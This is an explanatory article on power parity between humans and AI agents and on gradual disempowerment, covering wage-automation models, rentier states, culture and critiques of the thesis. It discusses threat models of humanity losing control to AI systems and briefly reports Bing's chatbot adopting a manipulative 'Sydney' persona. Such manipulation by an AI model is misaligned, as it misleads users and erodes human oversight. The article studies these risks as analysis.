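# Power parity between humans and AI agents, and the gradual disempowerment of humanity

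## What do power, parity and gradual disempowerment mean?

Power parity is a possible goal for the development of artificial intelligence (AI), in which people and AI agents would have roughly equal capability and roughly equal access to influence. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing and testing software or by negotiating a purchase. Parity is meant to guard against gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of people's say over economies, states and cultures that can happen without any AI seizing power. No founding text defines "power parity", and the writers who come closest to the idea want somewhat different things.

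### Alignment and its targets

The debate about parity is part of a wider debate about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what must be aligned with what. The alignment target is whatever the AI system must be aligned with.

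The choice of target can affect which technical changes researchers support. Suppose engineers get a language model, a system that produces text, to invent fewer facts. Jha and colleagues point out that researchers who want reliable tools will welcome the change, while those who fear an AI takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, revisits the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of alignment targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and adds that a clearly expressed intention may itself be faulty. All five targets describe something about the people the AI serves, and none determines how much power the AI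 should have.

There are four candidate targets for an AI system. It could follow instructions from its user or developer. It could share human values, which in the most demanding version means holding the values that people would endorse at the end of all reflection. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls this version "complete alignment" and considers it unnecessary for most purposes. The system could have a human-power objective, a goal that rewards it for increasing what people are able to achieve. Or it could aim at parity, acting so that people and AI agents stay roughly equal in capability and in access to influence.

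Parity is a relation between two populations, humans and AI agents, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a single model, just as nobody can learn how evenly a country's wealth is spread by auditing one household. Whether a system follows instructions, by contrast, is at least in principle a fact about that system. Großmann makes the general point that researchers usually treat alignment as a property of individual AI systems, although a society of people and machines also depends on how its members interact.

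### Power to and power over

Power in this debate usually means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes one might want. Money is the standard example, since it helps with almost any plan. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls this "power-to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. He distinguishes it from "power-over", the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do.

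Power-over need not harm anyone. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses the position to improve their skills and careers, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves the word "domination" for power-over that is illegitimate. He leaves open what makes it illegitimate, though one plausible factor is that the holder can use it against the interests of the people subject to it. The holder only needs the ability to do so, so a master who could mistreat his servants but doesn't still has power over them.

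Bales argues that power-over has a "dual nature": if one party dominates, another is dominated. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more with her life, and the patients can do more with theirs. AI agents could therefore gain a great deal of power-to while people lose none, or even gain some too. Bales notes, however, that agents acquire power-to partly by acquiring land, raw materials and factories, and where these are scarce, one party's gain can be another's loss. He uses the distinction between power-over and power-to to examine arguments about AI takeover, but it is just as useful for parity.

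Two people can have equal power-to while one has power over the other in a particular matter. For example, they can be about equal in wealth, talent and rank while one is the judge in the other's lawsuit. Someone who asks for parity because they fear domination would therefore also need to specify who may command whom, and with what right of appeal.

### Capability and access to influence

An agent's power-to consists of capability and access to influence. Capability is what the agent can do with given resources, such as plan, persuade, research or build. Access to influence is the rights, resources and positions through which capability affects the world, such as property, votes, offices and computing power.

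An agent can be very capable and still have almost no access. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles that of an ordinary adult human. Emma may not vote, own property or enter into contracts of her own accord, and she has no effective means of taking part in the decisions that affect her. Even if she were the best strategist alive and knew exactly which law should change, she still could not vote for the change, fund a campaign or hire a lawyer.

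In the opposite case, a city might require an old scheduling program to approve every building permit. The program would make frequent mistakes and be unable to compare two designs for a bridge. Its influence would come entirely from its position, since every builder would have to satisfy it to avoid a veto.

A veto is a special form of access, though, because blocking something takes less skill than steering it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. That person has complete access but is not "particularly empowered". The post also mentions people who rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions. They formally hold a veto, but it gives them little power if they cannot tell which decisions to refuse.

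Full parity therefore requires rough equality in both ingredients. A person with equal rights would still be far behind an agent that reasons a hundred times faster, and equal intelligence alone would not improve Emma's position. Each ingredient can also partly make up for a lack of the other. A sufficiently persuasive Emma could win over people who have votes, and a rich person can buy expert advice, so a rule that fixes only one ingredient may not hold for long.

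### Equal by which count?

"Roughly equal" could mean that one person has about as much power as one agent, or that all people together have about as much as all agents together. One of these can be true when the other is false.

In an invented example, eight billion people face 100 million AI agents, each ten times as capable as a person. Anyone who competes with an agent for a job or a contract is outmatched 10 to 1. In total, however, the agents are equivalent to one billion people, so people together lead 8 to 1. If the agents' owners then buy more computers and run 10 billion agents, the agents lead 12.5 to 1, although each agent is still only ten times as capable as a person.

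| Number of AI agents | Capability of each agent (one person = 1) | One agent against one person | All agents against 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | Agent leads 10 to 1 | People lead 8 to 1 |
| 800 million | 10 | Agent leads 10 to 1 | Equal |
| 10 billion | 10 | Agent leads 10 to 1 | Agents lead 12.5 to 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | Equal | Equal |

Both kinds of parity can hold at once only if the agents are about as capable as people and about as numerous. This condition is hard to meet because software is easy to duplicate. The LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists the ability to split a mind into any number of copies at trivial cost as one of AI's advantages over biological humans, apart from intelligence. In practice, the number of copies depends on the available computing power.

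Copies also complicate equal access to influence. Suppose a constitution grants one vote to every person and one to every agent. Any two individuals then have an equal say, but with 8 billion people and 10 billion agents, the agents hold 10 of every 18 votes and can win every election in which they vote together.

The sums in the table are crude because capability often does not add up. A thousand average bricklayers can build more than one superb bricklayer can, but a thousand average chess players who pool their ideas would probably still lose to a grandmaster. The sums also depend on a count of agents, and Bales remarks that it is unclear what counts as one AI system. Carlsmith raises the same puzzle about copies of one model, and suggests worrying less about the number and looking at how easily the copies can coordinate and whether they pursue roughly similar goals. By that standard,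 10 billion copies with one purpose are a bloc, unlike 8 billion people, who rarely agree. The 8-to-1 lead in the example may therefore overstate humans' advantage.

Another choice is whether to guarantee people a minimum amount of power or to set a ratio between their power and that of AI agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers a similar choice about people's unequal access to agents. Its suggestions include a threshold, under which everyone would have access to agents of sufficient quality, and measures to narrow gaps, such as limits on how concentrated the ability to use very large numbers of agents can become. Both approaches could also apply to power between people and AI. A guaranteed minimum might promise each person a vote, an income and a fixed amount of computing power, whatever the agents have, while a ratio would require people's power to rise as agents' power rose.

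A guaranteed minimum and an equal ratio can each exist without the other. If every person and every agent starts with 100 units of computing power and each agent's allotment then grows to 10,000, everyone still has the minimum of 100, but the ratio between a person and an agent has gone from 1:1 to 1:100. If every person and agent is instead cut to 10 units, the ratio stays equal but all of them are worse off. Strictly speaking, only the ratio is a form of parity. But much of what makes parity attractive, such as security against poverty and a voice that others cannot ignore, might come from a sufficiently generous minimum. The difference between the two standards grows as agents become more capable.

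Parity has no agreed formal definition as an alignment target. The nearest formal proposal is the human-power objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), updated in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It aims to manage the power balance between people and AI, but it rewards only human power and penalizes inequality only among people. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a system of mutual checks among people, states, enterprises and AI. Two other works discuss the balance of power mainly as a warning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that negotiation between people and AI would depend on such a balance, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) doubts that cooperation would continue if that balance were lost. None of these works defines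 equality between people and AI agents as the goal.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over society that can happen without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) introduced the term.

The central concept is influence, and heavy use of AI is not in itself a loss of it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that programmers who let AI write all of their code may simply be getting more done. Humanity also has no central body that exerts its influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

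The meaning of "human" influence is less clear. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humanity as a species has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world ruled by one human dictator would not qualify, because a human would still be in charge. An account of gradual disempowerment that covers only the species as a whole therefore leaves out the case in which a few people keep control of the machines and everyone else loses influence. Parity between "people" and AI would be worth little if it held only because of those few.

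The words "eventually irreversible" distinguish disempowerment from a temporary loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. It adds that formal authority could survive while effective influence disappears, so parliaments might go on passing laws that change nothing important. How much influence people have today is separate from how likely they are to regain what they have lost, and a society could do badly on one measure and tolerably on the other.

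Gradual disempowerment differs from some accounts of AI takeover in that AI systems do not seize power. Carlsmith, for instance, does not count it as a "loss of control" if people voluntarily hand power to AI systems, without manipulation or coercion, though he grants that the result can still be bad. Gradual disempowerment includes such handovers when nobody can undo them.

In April 2024, Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. People might receive less than 1% of world income but be treated well and enjoy a high standard of living, or they might live in perpetual poverty and oppression because of AI. Barnett thought the first future was acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely. He said that an argument for disempowerment in general may therefore seem alarming because readers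 have the second future in mind. He was commenting on Chris Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which presented a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung replied that his own notion of disempowerment fitted oppression or extinction but not the comfortable future, although he considered both outcomes significant.

People could receive a tiny share of world income and still be richer than they are today. If they now receive all of it and their share falls to 1% while the economy grows 200-fold, they end up with twice what they had. (With tenfold growth they would have a tenth.) Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on more than income, because income is only one route to influence. The trustees of a charity, for example, may draw no salary from it and still decide how it spends its money. If people with 1% of the income kept effective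 authority over laws and could reclaim a larger share whenever they chose, they would still be in charge. They would be disempowered, however comfortable, if they had little say and no way to regain what they had lost. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes that view of a humanity that lives well on a small fraction of the available resources, on the grounds that the small fraction permanently limits what people could become.

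Bales draws on an account of power-over in which a ruler who could mistreat people has power over them even if he never does. By the same reasoning, AI would have power over people who had no say, even if it treated them well.

A miserable future of perpetual oppression almost certainly counts as disempowerment, since it implies that the victims cannot end it. The disempowerment is *gradual* if people reached that future through a long series of ordinary decisions to delegate to AI systems, but it is a takeover if AI systems took power by force.

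Both futures can therefore count as disempowerment, but the term doesn't settle how good or bad they are. Barnett made this point again in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's post, noting that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that people do not generally regard this as a bad thing. The comparison is fair as far as relative decline goes. But aristocrats started far above their fellow citizens and moved towards parity with them, and where democracy followed they kept a vote. People with 1% of world income and no say over the rest would have fallen well below parity.

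## How could people lose influence if no AI tries to take it?

People could lose influence through a long series of decisions that each look sensible to whoever makes them. An accounting firm might buy software to do the work of its junior staff because its rivals already have, and a ministry might let an AI system decide benefit claims because human officials take months. Kulveit and colleagues argue that enough such decisions could leave humanity with no real say over its future, even if every AI system involved does what its users ask.

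"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that AI removes this need. Firms and governments that keep people involved anyway then fall behind their competitors. By the time most people notice how much influence they have lost, they may have no way to regain it.

Parts of this argument are older. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect people. He and Stuart Russell returned to the idea in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues extended the reasoning from the economy to the state and culture, which people might otherwise hope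 to use to control a runaway economy.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions depend on their work and cooperation. The resulting tendency of institutions to serve people is called implicit alignment.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how people benefit from being needed. A customer in a rich country can buy one whenever she likes because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, whether or not they care about her. She has money to spend mainly because someone will pay for her work. Governments also need people, since they could not collect taxes or keep order if most citizens refused to comply. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more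 than elections do, and that people easily overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

Existing institutions may not respond much to ordinary people. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If ordinary people already have so little influence, they might seem to have little left to lose to AI.

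Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they expressly do not claim that institutions are just. They also expect AI to make existing faults worse, because a system that is better at pursuing profit or attention will also be better at pursuing them where they harm people. In *Position*, the version they presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write more directly that AI may amplify existing misalignments. So the objection implies that institutions serve people less well to begin with, but it doesn't undermine the claim that AI could make them worse. It may even strengthen the argument, since a public that rarely gets its way now would struggle to correct a new problem.

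Competition might prevent well-meaning managers and ministers from stopping the process. Suppose two investment funds use the same AI system, and one of them requires a person to approve every trade. If the approvals add delay and rarely improve a decision, that fund earns less and its clients leave. Kulveit and colleagues quote the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and coauthors, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Employers also have to pay workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while AI systems come with few comparable costs.

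Expectations can speed up the change. If students believe that AI will soon read medical scans, fewer of them will train as radiologists. Hospitals will then have trouble hiring radiologists and more reason to buy the AI, even if the students' belief was premature. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

### The economy

People work for wages and spend them on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues note that for more than a century about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and that consumer spending amounts to about 70% of output. Firms therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI systems do the work and also choose the suppliers and investments, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

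The argument depends on wages falling, at least relative to the rest of the economy. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how that could happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can. The paper divides all work into tiny tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. The tasks complement one another, as bricks and mortar do, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest.

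At first, automation raises wages, because machines do the easy tasks in great quantity and human work on the remaining tasks becomes scarce by comparison. But each advance also leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, so more workers crowd into each one. Labour eventually stops being scarce, once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital (here, machines) and L is the amount of labour. From then on, a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same job.

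In one of their examples there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, L is 1 and general productivity is also 1, total output is Y = [Φ⁵/K⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4) and the wage is [Y(1 − Φ)]⁵. The formulas give the following results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
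|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak at about 6.8, when machines can do 82% of tasks, and then fall by 85%. Output grows throughout. As the share of tasks machines can do rises from 85% to 91%, output grows by about 15% while wages fall by five-sixths. A government that watched only economic growth would see nothing wrong, and one that extrapolated from the first 80% of automation would expect wages to keep rising.

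The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but in practice people would invest in more machines. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, wages would not reach their floor until machines could do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. If enough tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can rise forever, but if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In their simulations, this collapse happens whether full automation takes five years or 20. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks that machines can't do. In that case wages collapse but later recover as investment catches up.

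The economist Pascual Restrepo argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that, in the long run, a worker whose job AI can also do would earn the value of the computing needed to replace her. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's most demanding work would take 1,000 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce something worth 5 cents. Her hour would then be worth $50. No client would pay her $60, because $50 of computing would do the same job. But she would still have work at $50, because employing her frees computing for other uses.

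Restrepo's conclusion is more optimistic than Korinek and Suh's in one respect, because he expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. But wages stay near that higher level while the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing, so workers' share of income tends towards zero. Korinek and Suh's model has the same implication once automation is complete and capital continues to accumulate. Workers' share of income probably matters more for their influence than the level of their wages, because a workforce that produces 1% of output can threaten to withhold only about 1% of output, even if it is well paid.

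That point could be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations as all the machines. If computers needed as many operations as brains do for the same work, machine capacity would have to double about 23 times before people's share of the total fell to 1%. More efficient algorithms would bring the date forward, perhaps by a lot. But by this calculation, the world would have to both invent AGI and build an enormous number of computers before labour became economically unimportant.

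#### Would people keep some of the work?

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better than another at everything, both gain when the weaker one focuses on what it does least badly. People could likewise specialise in the work where AI's lead is smallest.

Restrepo accepts that people would find work, but denies that it would give them a growing share of income. Suppose AI designs bridges and people inspect them. The number of designs grows every year with the supply of computing, while the number of inspections hardly grows. Inspections become the bottleneck and their price rises, until it becomes worthwhile to use computers for them too. In Restrepo's model, the same thing happens to every task that growth depends on. People can still do such work and be paid for it, but the cost of the computing that could replace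 them limits what they earn.

AI might also create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, decides what she wants, drafts a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people could do long before such systems existed. If machines can do each of the operations, they can also do the next job that combines them. This argument seems right if machines match people at every operation, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, and Korinek and Suh treat that as an open question.

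Physical work might be the last work that people lose to machines. Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking over rough ground, can require a lot of computing, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds these computing requirements to Restrepo's calculations. If essential physical tasks take enough computing to automate, people can go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. They keep it indefinitely only if machines can never do those tasks or if the supply of computing stops growing.

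Some work might stay human because it isn't important enough to automate. Fortune (2026) presented this as the striking implication of Restrepo's paper, and said it may be true of much of what people do for a living. Restrepo's examples of work that growth does not depend on include crafts, hospitality and literature. This would be good news for people who enjoy such jobs, but it would do little for their influence. In Restrepo's model the work stays human because it is cheap, and the economy could keep growing without any more of it, so a strike by these workers would put little pressure on a government.

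Jobs that society reserves for people are more promising. Korinek and Suh call them "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep rising even after full automation became technically possible. Judges and lawmakers also hold authority directly, so reserving their posts would preserve people's influence as well as their income. But their authority would mean less if they signed whatever an AI adviser had drafted. A country that reserved many productive jobs would also give up some output, and the more it gave up, the more pressure it would face from competitors.

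#### Could people live on income from capital?

Falling wages do not have to make people poor. In the last row of the table, workers receive 1 unit of output and the owners of capital receive 10. Someone who works and owns an average amount of capital gets all 11, more than she could have had at any earlier stage, while a worker who owns no capital gets 1. The wage models therefore describe a transfer from workers to owners. They show a loss for humanity as a whole only if the owners also lose control of their capital.

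Kulveit and colleagues think that owners of capital might lose influence. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who warns these owners that the aristocracy declined in the industrial revolution. The new fortunes came from factories, and owning the old economy was not enough to control the new one. An investor today could avoid that mistake by buying a small piece of every company. But she would still need courts and police to protect her property, and would still have to decide what her companies should do. If AI systems make those decisions faster than she can follow them, she might receive the income without directing anything. Ownership could also end up with a few people, which is a danger even if AI serves them perfectly.

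Barnett's comfortable and miserable futures roughly match what Kulveit and colleagues call relative and absolute disempowerment. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Korinek and Suh's model gives this case some support, since wages in the model do worse when a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply. The absolute case is still the more speculative of the two, because it requires that neither income from property nor government support keep up with the price of food and housing, in an economy that could easily afford both.

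### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they depended on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to grant its soldiers political rights.

Oil states show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government can pay its police and buy the loyalty of powerful families even if the rest of the population is unproductive. It also has less financial reason to build schools, even if they would benefit children, because its revenue does not depend on what those children will earn. Citizens who pay little tax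 also tend to participate less in politics.

A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. Suppose a state collects 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. If millions of people lost their jobs, the budget crisis would force ministers to respond. If 80% came from ten AI companies instead, the same job losses might not affect the budget, but ministers would be alarmed if one of those companies threatened to move abroad.

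Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives make a large difference. Democracies that adopt AI might therefore do much better than the typical oil state.

In another way, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and guard its palaces, and AI could replace many of them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and police may turn against a government that mistreats their families. A government with autonomous weapons that follow orders would face neither restraint. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government detect and break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

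Officials restrain a state in small ways. A clerk can overlook a missing form when the rule would produce an absurd result, and a court can ask her why she did it. AI systems could apply rules faster and more consistently, and they would not take bribes. They might also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to understand them. Politicians might come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

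Rulers have reasons to make the change anyway. Rival states may gain a military or economic advantage if they automate first. An AI bureaucracy may be cheaper than a human one, and a leader who fears disloyal officials will like that obedient software does not build its own power base.

One reason for doubt is that political influence does not always follow economic usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet parties compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials whom the state still needs, and who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No known democracy has had almost its entire population in the pensioners' position. Still, the example suggests that votes can protect people long after their labour stops mattering, as long as someone enforces the result.

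### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs, values, art and media. People contribute to it by creating, choosing and passing on ideas. Until now every idea has needed people to carry it, which has limited how harmful an idea could become. For example, a creed that tells its followers to starve themselves tends to disappear as they die.

Cruel and destructive ideologies have lasted for generations, but only while enough people were alive and willing to maintain them. If AI systems write most texts, recommend them to readers and increasingly read them as well, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, and its survival would no longer depend on how it affects human communities.

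Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included these texts. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them. The episode shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily, but not that such patterns can thrive without human interest.

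People have their own reasons to bring AI into their culture. An AI companion is patient at any hour, unlike most friends, and an AI tutor costs far less than a human one. Once colleagues and friends rely on AI to find and discuss things, someone who refuses to use it will miss part of the conversation. Societies also need time to learn which new habits are harmful, as they did with spam and social media. AI may produce new kinds of persuasion faster than people can learn to recognise them.

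As with the economy, people could lose relative influence while their own culture flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose communities have little influence over the states they live in.

A loss of human influence is harder to establish in culture than in the other two domains. Wages and tax revenue can be measured, but culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it, a difficulty Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. If people in 2050 are happy to spend most of their time with AI companions, one observer will conclude that culture has served them well and another that it has changed them to suit the companions' makers. Companies still choose AI systems largely by whether human customers pay for them, which keeps some human influence over AI-made culture for as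 long as people have money to spend.

### How a loss in one domain weakens the others

If the economy stopped serving people, voters could ask the state to correct it, and if the state failed them, they could organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these defences can move the problem from one institution to another. Their main example is a government that redistributes the profits of AI.

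Imagine a country where AI has replaced most workers. Wages fall, and voters elect a party that promises every adult a monthly payment. The new government taxes AI companies to fund the payments. By most standards the policy succeeds, since nobody is hungry and many people enjoy their free time.

The policy also means that the government now funds the citizens who used to fund it. They can no longer put pressure on it by going on strike or refusing to pay tax, because it needs neither their labour nor their money. But the government could cut a troublesome region's payments or attach conditions to them. People's economic security now depends on their votes and the government's continued goodwill.

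Votes depend in turn on what people know and believe. The AI companies that provide most of the country's revenue may also run the systems through which citizens get their news, and they have an interest in low taxes and weak regulation. If worried voters ask the government to regulate what AI systems may tell people, and it does, it gains power over the opinions of the voters who are supposed to control it. If it does nothing, the companies keep that power. Either way, the people who receive the payments have less leverage over the government that pays them, meaning that they can withhold less from it and do less to penalize it.

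No step in this story requires a plot, and companies have used money in this way before. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes to smoking. Each step could go differently. A constitution could guarantee the payments, or citizens could own shares in the AI companies and receive dividends that no minister controls. The example still shows that redistribution alone is not enough to preserve people's influence, because it can replace their lost income but not the leverage that came with earning it.

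### Could people notice and reverse the loss?

Societies have often recovered from bad institutions. Kulveit and colleagues think recovery could fail this time because past institutions relied on people. Regimes that could not feed their workers or pay their soldiers eventually fell. A system that ran without human workers and soldiers could keep serving people badly indefinitely.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose the ability to respond. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse, because alarming news spreads more easily than a warning about the next 30 years. For example, a finance ministry might keep moving its long-range forecasters to the latest emergency until the best of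 them resign. It would then have to rely more on AI for forecasts, with fewer people who could judge them.

Sahoo argues that below some level of expertise, recovery becomes too expensive for any institution that has to justify its spending from year to year. Common safeguards also depend on expertise. A right to appeal against AI decisions, for example, does little without people who understand the decisions well enough to challenge them. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without such safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. These times depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast for any real government, but the simulations suggest that a safeguard may delay the loss without preventing it.

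The sociological objection to gradual scenarios is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback that worsens the loss of influence and almost none that slows it. They treat the public as passive. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

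Jedlička also believes that expectations about AI could change events before the technology does. If enough people become convinced that AI will take their livelihoods, they may elect governments that restrict it, or start a conflict serious enough to halt its development. Jedlička calls this turning point a "social singularity". It could come at different times in different places, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

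The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues describe a social mechanism, competition, but they say little about unions, parties or movements that might oppose it. Their paper contains two replies. AI-equipped security forces could make protest ineffective, and a country that restricted AI on its own could fall behind the countries that did not. The second reply is weaker if the restrictions come from a bloc as large as the European Union, which can afford to give up some growth, or from an international agreement.

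History does not prove Jedlička right either. The British government sent soldiers against the machine-breakers of 1811, who lost. Workers later won higher wages and the vote, but at that time factories and armies could not function without them. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this need gave workers much of their strength. Resistance to AI would therefore have the best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Jedlička allows that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and by then it might be too late.

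What counts as early depends on how fast organisations adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI agents' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which classed AI with electricity and the internet as a powerful but "normal" technology.

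This bears most directly on the claim that competition forces everyone to automate. A hospital or court does not immediately lose the people it serves when a rival buys better software. Licensing rules, professional habits and political opposition protect organisations that keep people involved, at least for a while. Slower automation would also help workers in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages can continue to rise if investment keeps pace with it.

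The argument of Kulveit and colleagues, however, does not depend on people losing influence quickly. If institutions come to depend on people a little less each decade, the outcome could be the same after a century. A slower pace would allow time to change who owns AI companies, how governments raise revenue and which decisions stay with people. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability, but do not expect them to manage these changes without serious reform.

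## Would AI that serves its users well prevent this?

A slow loss of influence gives people time to act if they see it coming, and AI might help them see it. Suppose every person had a loyal AI adviser that understood economics and politics better than any human expert. A shareholder could ask it whether a proposed merger would leave her with less say in ten years, and vote against the merger if so. It could also negotiate for her with other people's AIs, reaching agreements that would take human negotiators years.

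Several readers of "Gradual Disempowerment" have objected that good alignment would solve the problem it describes. They mean single-single alignment, in which one AI system does what one person wants. They argue that if this worked, people would not gradually become powerless, because their own AI advisers would warn them.

### The case for loyal advisers

The objection does not require people to be public-spirited. Board members, ministers and investors generally want to keep their positions, and each would ask an AI adviser how to do so. Competition might waste a lot of money, but as long as AI systems work for people, the winnings would still go to humans.

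The objection also has an answer to falling wages. In 2019 Christiano discussed what he called the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever one party does to gain influence over the future, another party with similar resources can copy. Someone who owned a millionth of the world's capital could have her AI invest it as shrewdly as the best funds do, and would still own about a millionth decades later, with or without a job. People who ignored their advisers would fall behind, but mostly to other people who listened. (Someone with no capital would keep her share of nothing, although she would still have a vote.)

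One difficulty is that a person's wishes can conflict. A man might tell his AI never to bring up politics and never to question his religion. If it obeys, it has served him as he asked, but he may still lose influence he would have wanted to keep. Its designers could have it give more weight to what he would want after reflection, but then they would be deciding which of his wishes count.

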